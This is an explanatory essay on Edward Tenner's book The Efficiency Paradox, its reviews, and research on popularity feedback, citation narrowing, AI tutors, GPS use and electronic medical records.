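# Edward Tenner's The Efficiency Paradox and what it said big data and algorithms cannot do

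## What does the book argue, and how was it received?

*The Efficiency Paradox: What Big Data Can't Do* is a book by the American historian of technology Edward Tenner, published by Knopf in April 2018. It is about the habit of saving time and money by leaving decisions to algorithms, the step-by-step procedures computers use to rank search results, plan routes and match passengers with drivers. "Big data" means the very large collections of records that these procedures search for patterns. Tenner relies on these systems himself and does not ask anyone to give them up, but he argues that people and institutions that try to be efficient all the time end up less efficient than if they had allowed some waste.

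Tenner took a doctorate in German history at the University of Chicago in 1972 but did not become a professor. From 1975 to 1991 he was a science editor at Princeton University Press, where he oversaw Richard Feynman's bestseller *QED*, according to Princeton Info's *Testing the Limits of Big Data*. He is now a Distinguished Scholar at the Smithsonian's Lemelson Center for the Study of Invention and Innovation. *Our Own Devices* (2003) is about how everyday objects such as chairs and sandals affect the body, but he made his name with *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), an account of "revenge effects", the unintended consequences of a technology that work against the purpose people adopted it for. In a *New York Times* review of *The Efficiency Paradox*, reprinted by the Iowa City Public Library, Gal Beckerman cites Tenner's example of football helmets, whose introduction led to more neck and spine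 injuries.

### Two kinds of efficiency

Tenner defines efficiency as making goods, supplying services or information, or handling transactions "with a minimum of waste". He separates it from effectiveness, which is how well a job gets done regardless of the resources used. In the Washington Examiner's *Efficiency Is a Choice*, the critic Alan Jacobs gives the example of a plough with an engine, which is far more effective than a horse-drawn one but uses about 13 times as much energy. The plough with an engine is therefore less efficient in its use of energy, though it is more efficient in its use of the farmer's time.

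By "efficient," Tenner mostly means time-saving, and he applies the word to any technology meant to shorten the human time a task takes. The historian Howard Segal, in *The American Scholar*'s *Too Much Information*, and the reviewer for Kirkus Reviews both noted that in current usage the word has shifted further, to mean done with the least human involvement. Several of Tenner's examples depend on what counts as efficient. A navigation app that sends drivers down side streets saves them minutes, but it looks much less efficient when the residents' time is counted too.

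Tenner writes that efficiency is an ancient practice but has been a doctrine for only about two centuries. In his first chapter, excerpted on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Efficiency Paradox*, he points out that the Romans had the optics, glassblowing and metalwork to make spectacles but never did, because ageing readers had educated slaves to read to them. The steam engine led people to ask how much work they could get from a unit of coal, and then to ask similar questions about business and society.

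The factories of that era relied on what Tenner calls continuous-process efficiency, making things in an unbroken stream instead of one at a time. The American millwright Oliver Evans used a chain of buckets to lift grain to the top of a mill, then let it travel down through each stage of milling, moved along by belts and screws. Paper was made in single sheets until a French printer, Nicolas-Louis Robert, thought of forming it on a moving screen. The machine bankrupted the Fourdriniers, for whom it is named, and the engineer Bryan Donkin made it usable.

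Platform efficiency, the newer kind, is the saving that comes from gathering data and using it to match people with goods, services or information, very quickly and at very little cost per match. Uber, Amazon and Google all work this way. Tenner thinks platform efficiency is far more profitable than the older kind and much harder to picture, since nothing in Silicon Valley is as imposing as a steel mill.

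### The paradox as an argument

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Algorithms learn from records of what people have already done, so they are good at making familiar things cheaper and poor at finding new ones.
2. The inventions behind the largest gains in efficiency broke with the record, and their makers got there through failures and detours that looked like waste at the time.
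3. Anyone who tries to remove all waste removes that sort too, and lets go of the skills and spare capacity that people need on the day a system fails.
4. Constant efficiency therefore succeeds in the short run and lowers efficiency in the long run.

Tenner stated the conclusion in similar terms in The Verge's *Why trying to be too efficient will make us less efficient*. In the book, he expects some readers to call it a heresy and others a truism.

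The second step of the argument relies largely on the example of the photocopier, which also led Tenner to write the book. He had been planning a study of the good that comes out of setbacks, based on the inventions of the 1930s, when the copier's long history turned him towards the present subject. Chester Carlson patented dry photocopying in 1938, but the Haloid company of Rochester did not introduce the Xerox 914 until 1959, after repeated failures. In a 2019 TED talk transcribed by Amara, Tenner talks at length about the fires. The finished machine had a built-in "scorch eliminator", a small fire extinguisher. He says most corporations would never have put up with it.

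The copier is a good example, but it was a success, and Tenner himself writes that most such hunches fail. The conclusion follows only if the wasteful projects that succeed make up for the ones that fail, and one copier's history is not enough to show whether they do.

Tenner makes a similar case about whole economies, based on opportunity cost, the value of what the same money and talent could have produced elsewhere. Investors prefer platform startups because they can make a lot of money fairly quickly, whereas a better battery takes slow, expensive and messy chemistry. According to UnHerd's *If you want to get ahead take a risk* (2019), Tenner borrows here from Clayton Christensen, Derek van Bever and Bryan Mezue, who distinguish "efficiency innovation", which brings existing goods to more people at lower prices, from "market-creating innovation", which yields new products but takes longer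 to produce results. He suggests that this lost opportunity may be the most serious unintended consequence of platform efficiency. He also admits that he cannot identify the missing technologies, or rule out that they are already well advanced. The admission is fair-minded, but it greatly weakens his claim by leaving it a conjecture about inventions that nobody can identify.

### The seven deadly sins

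The preface, "The Seven Deadly Sins of Efficiency", lists seven ways efficiency does damage. Jacobs quotes Tenner's names for three of them, "counterserendipity", "data deluge" and "skill erosion". The fullest account of the other four is a reviewer's paraphrase in Ramapo College's *Effective Learning is Inefficient*, so their wording may not be Tenner's.

Counterserendipity is the narrowing of search and recommendation until unexpected finds become rare. Tenner gave Knowledge at Wharton an example of the opposite from his own life. John Kennedy Jr., then editor of the magazine *George*, went into a bookshop for one book and happened to see one of Tenner's. He called Tenner, they had lunch, and Tenner wrote a couple of articles for him. A related problem is hyperfocus, in which attention to the immediate task hides the larger pattern. A driver who follows spoken directions can arrive without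 knowing how the town is laid out, which a paper map would have shown.

Another group of sins involves breakdowns. In a self-amplifying cascade, one failure sets off the next, as when a fallen tree blacks out a region. Skill erosion is the loss of an ability through reliance on a device that performs it, and Tenner's starkest example is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 an iced-over airspeed sensor forced the crew to take over from the autopilot. The problem was manageable, but they were so unprepared for it that they stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Monoculture means copying one successful solution everywhere until a change in conditions makes all the copies fail at once. Tenner's example is Ireland, where the potatoes were genetically identical plants of a very productive breed called the Lumper. When blight came, a million people died and two million emigrated, although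 he adds that British exploitation and callousness played a part. He sees the same danger in hiring software. He told Publishers Weekly that a firm that picks recruits to resemble its current best salespeople will have a very effective team until the market changes.

The remaining two sins concern measurement. Numerical targets have perverse effects when people work to meet the number, as teachers do when they teach to the test. A data deluge is more information than anyone can make sense of, as with hospital alarms. In an excerpt from the book's medicine chapter, Tenner reports that the intensive care units of one San Francisco hospital, with about 66 patients, produced at least 2.5 million alerts a month.

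These seven do not all support the paradox equally well. Skill erosion, cascades and monoculture fit it exactly, because each brings steady small savings and then a rare large loss. Even in these cases, the losses may or may not exceed the savings, and a full account of autopilots would have to include the crashes they prevent. Hospital alarms fit less well because they waste a nurse's time on the same shift instead of causing a loss later. Tenner himself calls them one of the more tractable problems, since aircraft makers have already dealt with something similar by ranking warnings by urgency. If better engineering can fix the alarms too, they are weak evidence that efficiency defeats itself.

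### Between Kelly and Carr

Tenner places himself in a "great middle range" of writers who doubt technological utopias but don't expect a meltdown. Kevin Kelly, who wrote *What Technology Wants* (2010), is on one side of that range, and Jacobs counts him among the techno-utopians. Nicholas Carr, whom Tenner calls a pessimist, is on the other. Carr's *The Glass Cage* (2014) describes how automation wears away human abilities. Tenner says he considers technological optimism "on balance, a blessing".

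Tenner differs clearly from Kelly. Segal complains that Kelly, like the futurist Ray Kurzweil, writes as though little of importance happened before 1970, whereas Tenner's book starts with flour mills and paper machines. Tenner is harder to distinguish from Carr, whose main theme is skill erosion. Jacobs thought the tone of Tenner's book and most of the remedies in its last chapter were closer to Carr than Tenner wanted to admit.

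Jacobs seems right about skill erosion, but two of Tenner's points are separate from it. His worry about batteries and venture capital concerns investment, and it would stand even if automation harmed nobody's abilities. He also holds that an algorithm combined with human judgement does far better than either alone, which is a claim about results and could turn out false in a given field. He does little to defend this claim in general terms. He calls it obvious in the first chapter, and in a radio interview with Brodie (2019) he called the balance of machine and human skill "really obvious". Tenner's middle position does differ from Carr's, though much of the difference is temperament.

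### The reviews

Most reviewers liked the book, especially its history. Segal called it "the foremost study to date of efficiency's unexpected outcomes", and the only comparable book he named was Jennifer Karns Alexander's *The Mantra of Efficiency* (2008). He was a friendly reader who had praised both of Tenner's earlier books in *Nature*, according to extracts on Tenner's website. Jacobs was much less friendly but still found the "rich historical context" valuable. *Nature* called the new book "perceptive", according to a trimmed quotation on the book's Libro.fm page, and Kirkus Reviews ranked it among the best recent critiques of technological overreach. In the opening paragraph of his *Wall Street Journal* review, reproduced by beSpacific, Gregg Easterbrook called it "skillful and lucid" and well timed, because it came out just as the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had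 mined Facebook data to sway voters.

Beckerman was more specific in his praise, crediting Tenner with a new way to criticize Silicon Valley. Other critics accuse it of deepening inequality or weakening democracy, charges its engineers can dismiss, whereas Tenner questions the efficiency they pride themselves on. If Tenner is right, the platforms fall short by their own standard, so readers can object to them without sharing his tastes or politics.

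Reviewers disagreed about how easy the book is to follow. Jacobs struggled to parse some passages, and Natalie Browning in *Library Journal* found the paradoxes "sometimes confusing to follow" and advised lay readers against the book. David Pitt in *Booklist* thought it entirely accessible to lay readers. Jacobs's main example is a paragraph that opens in the Middle Ages and jumps back to Roman spectacles and cloth presses, for reasons he could not make out. Tenner uses the Romans, who could have saved themselves effort but saw no need to, as evidence that efficiency as a doctrine came later. He should have said so, but his reasoning still holds. Book Marks has an extract from a review whose author objects to the number of studies Tenner cites and to some padding. It is probably from Easterbrook's review as well, since it refers to "Mr. Tenner".

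Joshua Kim, who praised the book in Inside Higher Ed and recommended it to every university president, had one small complaint about its accuracy. He was surprised to find himself described as a defender of textbooks that cost hundreds of dollars, when he had only been trying to explain why professors keep choosing them. Kim didn't take offense, but the book relies on many other people's findings, and a mistake like this is a reason to check the important ones at the source.

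Beckerman saw "no groundbreaking insight" into the dehumanising effects of big data and thought Cathy O'Neil and Evgeny Morozov had done more of the pioneering work. David Bantz, in the library journal *Choice*, recommended the book to general readers and undergraduates but said that specialists would find few surprises. Henry Mintzberg had made part of Tenner's argument much earlier. In *A Note on that Dirty Word “Efficiency”* (1982), he argued that efficiency in practice means measurable efficiency, and that organisations therefore neglect whatever is hard to measure, such as social costs. Tenner's point about the sin of metrics is therefore less original, though this doesn't make it less true.

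Beckerman and Jacobs both called the argument obvious, and the criticism is fair. Tenner half accepts it when he writes that "we sometimes need to be reminded of the obvious". Taken literally, the paradox is about people who try to be efficient at all times. Hardly anyone does, so the claim is hard to dispute but doesn't tell us much. It becomes informative only if it means that people have already pursued efficiency too far in how they search, teach, find their way or treat the sick, and showing that requires evidence from each of those fields, not just general reasoning about waste.

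Reviewers also found Tenner too moderate, a complaint that was partly about his prose. Beckerman, who called him a "staunch moderate", thought the book read like a report from "a concerned think tank", but conceded that moderation may be hard to write about with passion. Jacobs makes a more serious criticism. He quotes the conclusion's "obvious point", that new and old technologies can each be right for some uses and wrong for others, and finds it rather too obvious. A believer in full automation could agree with it and change nothing, because it leaves open how much waste to keep and where. When The Verge asked who should help people decide which trade-offs matter, Tenner answered that this was not a book on policy, and that everybody can recognise what works for them.

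## Do search engines and platforms narrow what people find?

Tenner thinks they do, because search engines and recommendation systems learn from what earlier users chose. A search engine ranks pages higher if other people have already linked to or clicked on them. Users mostly look at the top of the list, so those pages collect more links and clicks, which keeps them there or moves them higher. According to the Publishers Weekly review reprinted by the Iowa City Public Library, Tenner worries that random early advantages can turn into lasting bias in systems such as PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages by the links to them. Amazon similarly bases its suggestions on past purchases. In a passage quoted in The American Scholar, Tenner writes that all this makes the world more predictable but deprives people of "the benefits of occasional randomization and of productive mistakes".

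Sociologists call this kind of loop cumulative advantage, and it is much older than computers. Tenner gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of the publishers who turned down Harry Potter because it did not fit their pattern of a successful children's book. Algorithms are to blame only for strengthening the loop.

Chance can put one song ahead of another that is equally good, as a simple example (not Tenner's) shows. Songs A and B start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener is equally likely to pick either. If that listener picks A, then A has two of the three downloads, and the second listener picks it with probability 2/3. After two listeners, A is equally likely to have one, two or three of the four downloads.

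The same thing happens with any number of listeners. After n of them, any particular order of choices in which k people picked A has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n+1), whatever k is. With 98 listeners, A is as likely to finish with 1 download as with 50 or 99. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, one of the songs ends up with more than three-quarters of the downloads. The song the first listener picks has a 3 in 4 chance of finishing ahead, although it is no better than the other.

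### The song experiments

The listeners in that example have no taste of their own. Tenner told Knowledge at Wharton about studies of real listeners, in which a small difference in early preferences can "snowball" and distort what people would otherwise think of the songs. He did not name a study, but he was probably thinking of *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in *Science* in 2006.

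The researchers set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruits from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same songs compete eight times.

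Downloads were more unequal in every world than among people who chose without seeing the download counts. The hits also differed from world to world. Watts later wrote, in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, that "Lockdown" ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with the songs in random positions on a grid and once in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The column made success more unequal and harder to predict. Search engines also show results in a ranked list, so they may have a similar effect.

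Chance had limits, though, as the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argued that the early accidents would mostly have corrected themselves if the experiments had run longer. A worse song can keep its lead only if the next listener's probability of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. The imaginary listeners above just meet this condition, because their probability equals the share, but real people usually don't. Suppose 15% of people would choose the worse of two songs if left alone, but 95% of the early listeners happen to choose it. If later listeners give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of them will choose it. That weakens the crowd's signal for the listeners after them, and the song's share drifts down towards 15%.

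Van de Rijt compared the first and second halves of the downloads in each world of the original data. Popularity had moved closer to quality in 15 of the 16 worlds. He also examined *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people in which Salganik and Watts reversed the order of the download counts partway through. Most songs then took on some of their false popularity, but in every pair van de Rijt checked, the better song was regaining ground when the experiment stopped. In his own new experiment with seven pairs of pictures, texts and song clips, the better option eventually won each time.

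This is a strong reply to the idea that a crowd can stay wrong indefinitely, but a weaker defence of search engines. Van de Rijt assumes that people can easily reach the unpopular options, and he says that limited shelf space or uneven media attention would change the result. His own figures show that a ranked list has a similar effect. When the songs were in random positions, the correlation between popularity and quality in the later half averaged 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 expected if people had chosen on quality alone. When the most downloaded songs came first, it averaged 0.66, against an expected 0.75. This happened with a list of only 48 songs, which a determined visitor could scroll through to the end.

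Popularity counts can also affect what people make. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, a recent paper by Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,008 people. Each participant saw up to 12 small black-and-white images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the collection. In half the collections, people could see how often others had picked each image. These collections became less varied, and people made smaller changes to the images they chose.

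The researchers estimated that visible counts raised the share of choices that simply followed popularity from 5% to 26%. Random choices fell from 43% to 26%, while choices based on the image itself fell only slightly. This is good support for Tenner, because the counts mostly displaced his "occasional randomization". Outside raters also found the images less creative when counts were visible, but only for the first 48 of the 60 rounds. After that the difference shrank and may have reversed, so the counts may only have delayed creativity.

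### Are scientists citing fewer papers?

The book's main evidence on search comes from science. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, the sociologist James Evans (2008) used a database of 34 million articles to compare what scholars cited with which journal issues were online. As more issues came online, scholars cited fewer and newer articles, even though search engines should help them read more widely by turning up a forgotten 19th-century paper as easily as one from last month. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a publishing blog, put the effect at 14% fewer distinct articles cited for each year of a journal available online.

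Evans's explanation was that people browse in a library but search online. He told the National Science Foundation for *Research Publications Online* (2008) that search tools sort results by date and relevance, and that readers then follow links to papers others have already cited. He thought this helped scientists agree sooner but risked losing good ideas that nobody picked up quickly. The effect was strongest in the life sciences and weaker in business and law. It resembles counterserendipity, but popularity is only part of it, because a search tool that sorted purely by date would also push scholars towards newer papers, without any feedback loop.

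Other researchers disputed both what Evans's result meant and whether it held for science as a whole. Harnad (2008), in *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?*, suggested that scholars used to cite whatever their library could afford, and that once they could reach everything, they could cite only the best. Astrophysicists, who already had free access to nearly everything in their field, had slightly shorter reference lists as a result. Harnad did not deny some bandwagon effect too. Fewer citations alone cannot show whether Evans or Harnad is right, because scholars could cite fewer papers either by following the crowd or by picking the best work.

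Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, went further and argued that citations were spreading out. They counted the citations that more than 27 million papers received within a few years of publication. In medicine, 24% of the papers from 1990 received 80% of the citations. By 2005, that share was spread over 33% of the papers. The natural and social sciences showed the same trend, while the humanities showed none. The index of concentration that Evans had used also fell, though they noted that this mostly reflects the growing number of papers.

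Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treat papers that nobody cites. Evans worked from reference lists, which can't include those papers, whereas Larivière and colleagues counted them in most of their measures. Leaving them out can reverse the result, as a made-up example shows. Out of ten papers, five get ten citations each and five get none. In a later batch of ten, five again get ten each, but the other five now get one each. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper has nearly all of them. It falls from 0.50 to 0.41 if all ten papers are counted, but rises from 0 to 0.41 if uncited papers are left out.

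A similar pattern appears in real data. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, measured concentration in the same journals from 1980 to 2020, with and without uncited papers. It fell by 5% to 8% when uncited papers were included, but rose by 4% to 7% when it was calculated from reference lists, which leave them out. Over a similar period, the proportion of papers still uncited after ten years dropped from 34% to 11%.

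It makes more sense to include the uncited papers, since the worry is that good work goes unnoticed, and a paper's first citation shows that somebody noticed it. On that basis, scientists as a whole are not paying attention to fewer papers now. Evans could still be right that searching online tends to narrow their attention. Larivière and colleagues did not measure online access and admitted that they could not rule this out, and other changes, such as longer reference lists, may have outweighed the effect.

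### Newspapers and AI answers

Tenner also thinks platforms reduce the amount of worthwhile material there is to find. He told Knowledge at Wharton that social media platforms "have kind of undermined themselves" by taking so much advertising money from newspapers and magazines that they weakened the original reporting social media should rest on.

If social media undermined itself by harming journalism, that would be a very good example of the efficiency paradox, but Tenner gave no figures for it. A fall in newspaper income would establish only half of the claim. The platforms would have to suffer too, and they may not if their users are just as happy to talk about something other than news.

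The argument applies better to AI search. When a search engine answers a question by summarizing a news story, the reader has less need to open the story, and the publisher can lose the visit and its advertising revenue. The engine also depends on publishers more directly than a social network does, because it can't accurately answer a question about last night's council meeting unless someone reported on it. If publishers lose enough readers this way to cut back on reporting, the engine's answers will get worse too.

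### AI tools and the range of science

Evans returned to the narrowing of science with a much larger study, which *Nature* accepted for publication. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, and it found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

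To measure the range of topics, the researchers gave each paper a position in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. A sample of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than a sample of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so researchers tended to focus on a popular result without taking much notice of each other's work.

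This looks like Tenner's paradox because individual scientists gain while science as a whole loses, but the loss is small, and the researchers say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. AI papers were also less than 1% of the total, so a narrower range among them is weak evidence that science as a whole has narrowed. Most of the AI papers used older methods that need large datasets, and the results for large language models are only preliminary.

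The cause also seems to differ from the one Tenner emphasises. A topic's existing popularity had almost no bearing on how much AI research it attracted. The amount of available data did, which fits his more general point that algorithms rely on past records. Language models might also narrow the range of ideas by giving similar suggestions to everyone who asks. Each person could then have a better idea while the group had fewer different ones, and a study of research topics might not detect this.

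There is better evidence that narrowing affects people who hope to be found than people who are searching. Listeners in the song experiments still mostly found the best songs, and scientists cite a larger proportion of what their colleagues publish than they did in 1990. But a band whose songs are good but not outstanding may depend heavily on who happens to hear them first. In science, questions with little data risk being left out, and so do some beginners. The average team using AI has two junior scientists, compared with nearly three on other teams.

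## Do automated teaching, navigation and medicine cost people skill and time?

Tenner thinks teaching machines have a long record of disappointing their promoters. In his interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he gives the example of Thomas Edison, who said that textbooks were only 3% efficient and started a company to make science films for schools. Edison invented a projector suited to classrooms, but it sold badly. Tenner says this was because Edison, a brilliant dropout, had never taught a class and did not understand what science teaching involves.

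In the Washington Examiner, Jacobs found the teaching chapter the book's most helpful, both on the excitement about mass teaching on screens and on the letdown that followed. Tenner suspects that these schemes have problems nobody can fix, because entrepreneurs, foundation executives, administrators and politicians devise them, not classroom teachers. The psychologist B.F. Skinner doesn't fit this explanation well, since he had taught, which Tenner says was rare among people in this field. Skinner's programmed learning broke a subject into small steps and had pupils answer a question at each one before going on, but it was not very successful either.

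Tenner accepted that algorithms might one day tutor well, but he thought technological solutions were "likely to remain inefficient at teaching critical judgment or creativity". He wrote this several years before ChatGPT, and researchers have since run dozens of experiments on AI tutors.

### Notes by hand

Tenner argues that students often learn more from a desirable difficulty, an obstacle that slows learning now but improves understanding or memory later. His example is taking lecture notes by hand. A fast typist can copy the lecturer without thinking, but few people can write that fast by hand, so most have to work out what matters and put it in their own words.

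The best-known evidence comes from Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014), who showed 67 Princeton students a TED talk of about 15 minutes. Some took notes by hand and others on laptops without internet access. Half an hour later, both groups remembered facts equally well, but the handwriting group did better on questions about concepts, such as how Japan and Sweden differ in their approach to equality. The gap was about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

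The typists wrote nearly twice as many words as the people who wrote by hand, but only about 15% of the three-word sequences in their notes matched the lecture, compared with 9% in the handwritten notes. In a second experiment, the researchers asked some of the typists to use their own words, but this did not reduce their copying.

Urry, Crittle and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet*, repeated the first experiment with 142 students at Tufts University. The typists again wrote more and copied more, but this time they did no worse on the quiz, even on the questions about concepts. Combining eight similar studies also showed no significant advantage for handwriting.

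A larger review by Flanigan, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), *Typed Versus Handwritten Lecture Notes and College Student Achievement*, did find an advantage for handwriting, of about 0.25 standard deviations across 24 studies with 3,005 college students. Kuepper-Tetzel, in *Handwritten versus Typed Note-Taking Effects on College Students' Performance*, says this could mean that 9.5% of students who write by hand would get an A, against 6% of those who type. The reviewers concluded that handwritten notes are better to study from, but only 9 of their 49 comparisons gave students a set time to study their notes. An earlier review had found that the advantage disappeared when students studied their notes.

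So handwriting probably helps a little, though it is less clear that paraphrasing is the reason. Tenner's general point doesn't depend on handwriting, because psychologists have stronger evidence for other desirable difficulties, such as spacing out study sessions and testing oneself instead of rereading.

### AI tutors

A chatbot that answers homework questions removes nearly all the difficulty, desirable or not. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested the effect on learning with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025.

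The experiment covered about 15% of a semester's maths in three grades, in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on their own, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes to practise with their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a guarded version of it, and kept the rest of the session the same. The guarded version had the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than the answer.

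| Practice method | Average practice score (out of 100) | Average exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guarded chatbot | 65 | 32 |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam. The most common message they sent it was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main trouble was pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch", rather than being misled by its mistakes. GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the same message, but its faulty reasoning on a practice problem made little difference to how pupils did on the matching exam problem. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which may make copying from them more tempting.

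With the guarded chatbot, pupils' practice scores more than doubled, but they did no better in the exam than pupils who had only books. They believed they had done better, and pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had done worse. Tenner warned Knowledge at Wharton of this problem, saying that fluency "does not necessarily translate into understanding".

AI tutoring had a much better result in a Harvard experiment. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, gave 194 physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. Half had the class first. In class, students worked through problems together and the teacher gave feedback, a method called active learning. The tutor took them through the same problems one step at a time, using solutions the teachers had written. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons,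 3.5 after a class and 4.5 after a session with the tutor. The tutor session typically took 49 minutes, compared with 60 for the class.

This is a gain in both learning and time, but the students took the test straight after the lesson, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. The researchers had 174 scores from the classes and 142 from the AI sessions, and if the missing students were less keen, the tutor's measured lead is too large. Staff also supervised the home sessions over Zoom, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. Kestin told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report, who wrote the article, that the tutor was best for introducing a topic before class and that people are still better at judging what a particular student needs.

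Other trials suggest that AI can tutor about as well as people. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. In Google and Eedi's *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils at five British schools got maths help by chat. Those with Google's LearnLM model then solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone.

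AI tutoring may work less well when nobody makes students use it. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. The estimated effect on grades is weaker across all courses, and because the trial had only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could have affected it. Still, the large fall in activity suggests that some students treated the tutor as a substitute for the course.

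### Judgment and creativity

Most of these trials tested whether students could solve set problems, so they provide little evidence about Tenner's forecast. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, came closer to testing it by having 211 undergraduates write analytical essays. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write about 500 words on it. Only some could use ordinary AI tools. A week later, everyone took a test and wrote a second essay on the same topic without help.

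Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on a test right after the first essay, and 5.1 points higher a week later. The essays they wrote without AI were also clearer and more relevant to the question. They spent the same total time as the other students, but more of it reading and less writing. This conflicts with a simple version of desirable difficulty, because these students skipped some of the hard work and learned more.

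Students who asked the AI to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it draft their essays improved on the first essay but lost that improvement by the second. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested to begin with.

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, fits Tenner's argument better. Over 400 pupils at seven English secondary schools studied two history passages, one with a chatbot and the other by taking notes, with or without a chatbot. The pupils enjoyed the chatbot more, but three days later they understood and remembered more of the passage they had taken notes on, whether or not they had also used a chatbot for it.

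Tenner was right that making a task easier can leave students knowing less, but his concession that algorithms might learn to tutor has held up better than his forecast. Contractor and Reyes's essays are some evidence that AI can help with analysis, at least on a topic students have just read about. None of these trials tested creativity. It would also be hard to attribute a student's judgment to an hour with a tutor, since people usually develop judgment over years.

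### Finding the way

Tenner at first criticized Waze, Google's navigation app, but later began using it. He told Knowledge at Wharton that it occasionally makes "a terrific blunder", and that drivers can avoid these small disasters if they keep track of where they are and trust their common sense. That takes some knowledge of the area, which he fears the app keeps people from acquiring. According to The American Scholar, he makes the same complaint about hikers and climbers who depend on GPS, the satellite system behind these apps. If their battery dies, they are in much more trouble than a driver in a town would be.

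London's cab drivers are the book's main example of people navigating without a device. They typically spend three years memorising the city for a licensing exam, and can then find shortcuts and avoid dangerous streets from memory. Woollett and Maguire (2011) followed 79 trainees and scanned their brains before and after training. The back of the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, grew in the 39 who qualified but not in those who failed.

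The scans show what years of practice can build, but not that an app takes anything away. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested this more directly by having 50 regular drivers find their way around a virtual environment without help. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. When the researchers retested 13 of them three years later, those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most. This fits Tenner's account of skill erosion, but 13 is a very small sample. Nobody assigned the drivers to use GPS or not, so those whose memory was already getting worse may have turned to it for help.

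Even if GPS weakens spatial memory, using it may still be sensible for most drivers. Three years of study is reasonable for someone who will drive a cab in London for decades, but it would be absurd for a visitor. An app also gives drivers live traffic reports, which they can't get from memory.

Tenner's point about ride-hailing concerns time rather than skill. He said in interviews that people were choosing Uber and Lyft over public transport, which was adding to congestion. Erhardt and colleagues (2019) found that the hours vehicles lost to weekday traffic delays in San Francisco rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016. Using a traffic model, they estimated that the rise would have been 22% without ride-hailing. That estimate depends on the model, but the finding supports Tenner, at least for one dense city. Ride-hailing passengers may well save time while slowing everyone else on the road, including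 people on buses.

### Doctors and their records

Electronic medical records were supposed to make medicine safer as well as faster. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medication errors killed about 7,000 Americans a year, and doctors' handwriting was one cause. Typed prescriptions are legible, and electronic records are easier to share. But Tenner told Knowledge at Wharton that the new records shifted work to doctors and their staff, who had to enter everything in a standard form. Hospitals' systems also had trouble exchanging records, and many doctors complained of burnout.

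The book takes its figure for doctors' time from a 2016 study by Sinsky and colleagues, in which observers followed 57 American doctors through their working days. The doctors spent 27% of their time in the office face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work, or nearly two hours for every hour with a patient. The study does not show how much of this work computers added, because it did not observe the same doctors when they used paper records, which also involved notes and forms.

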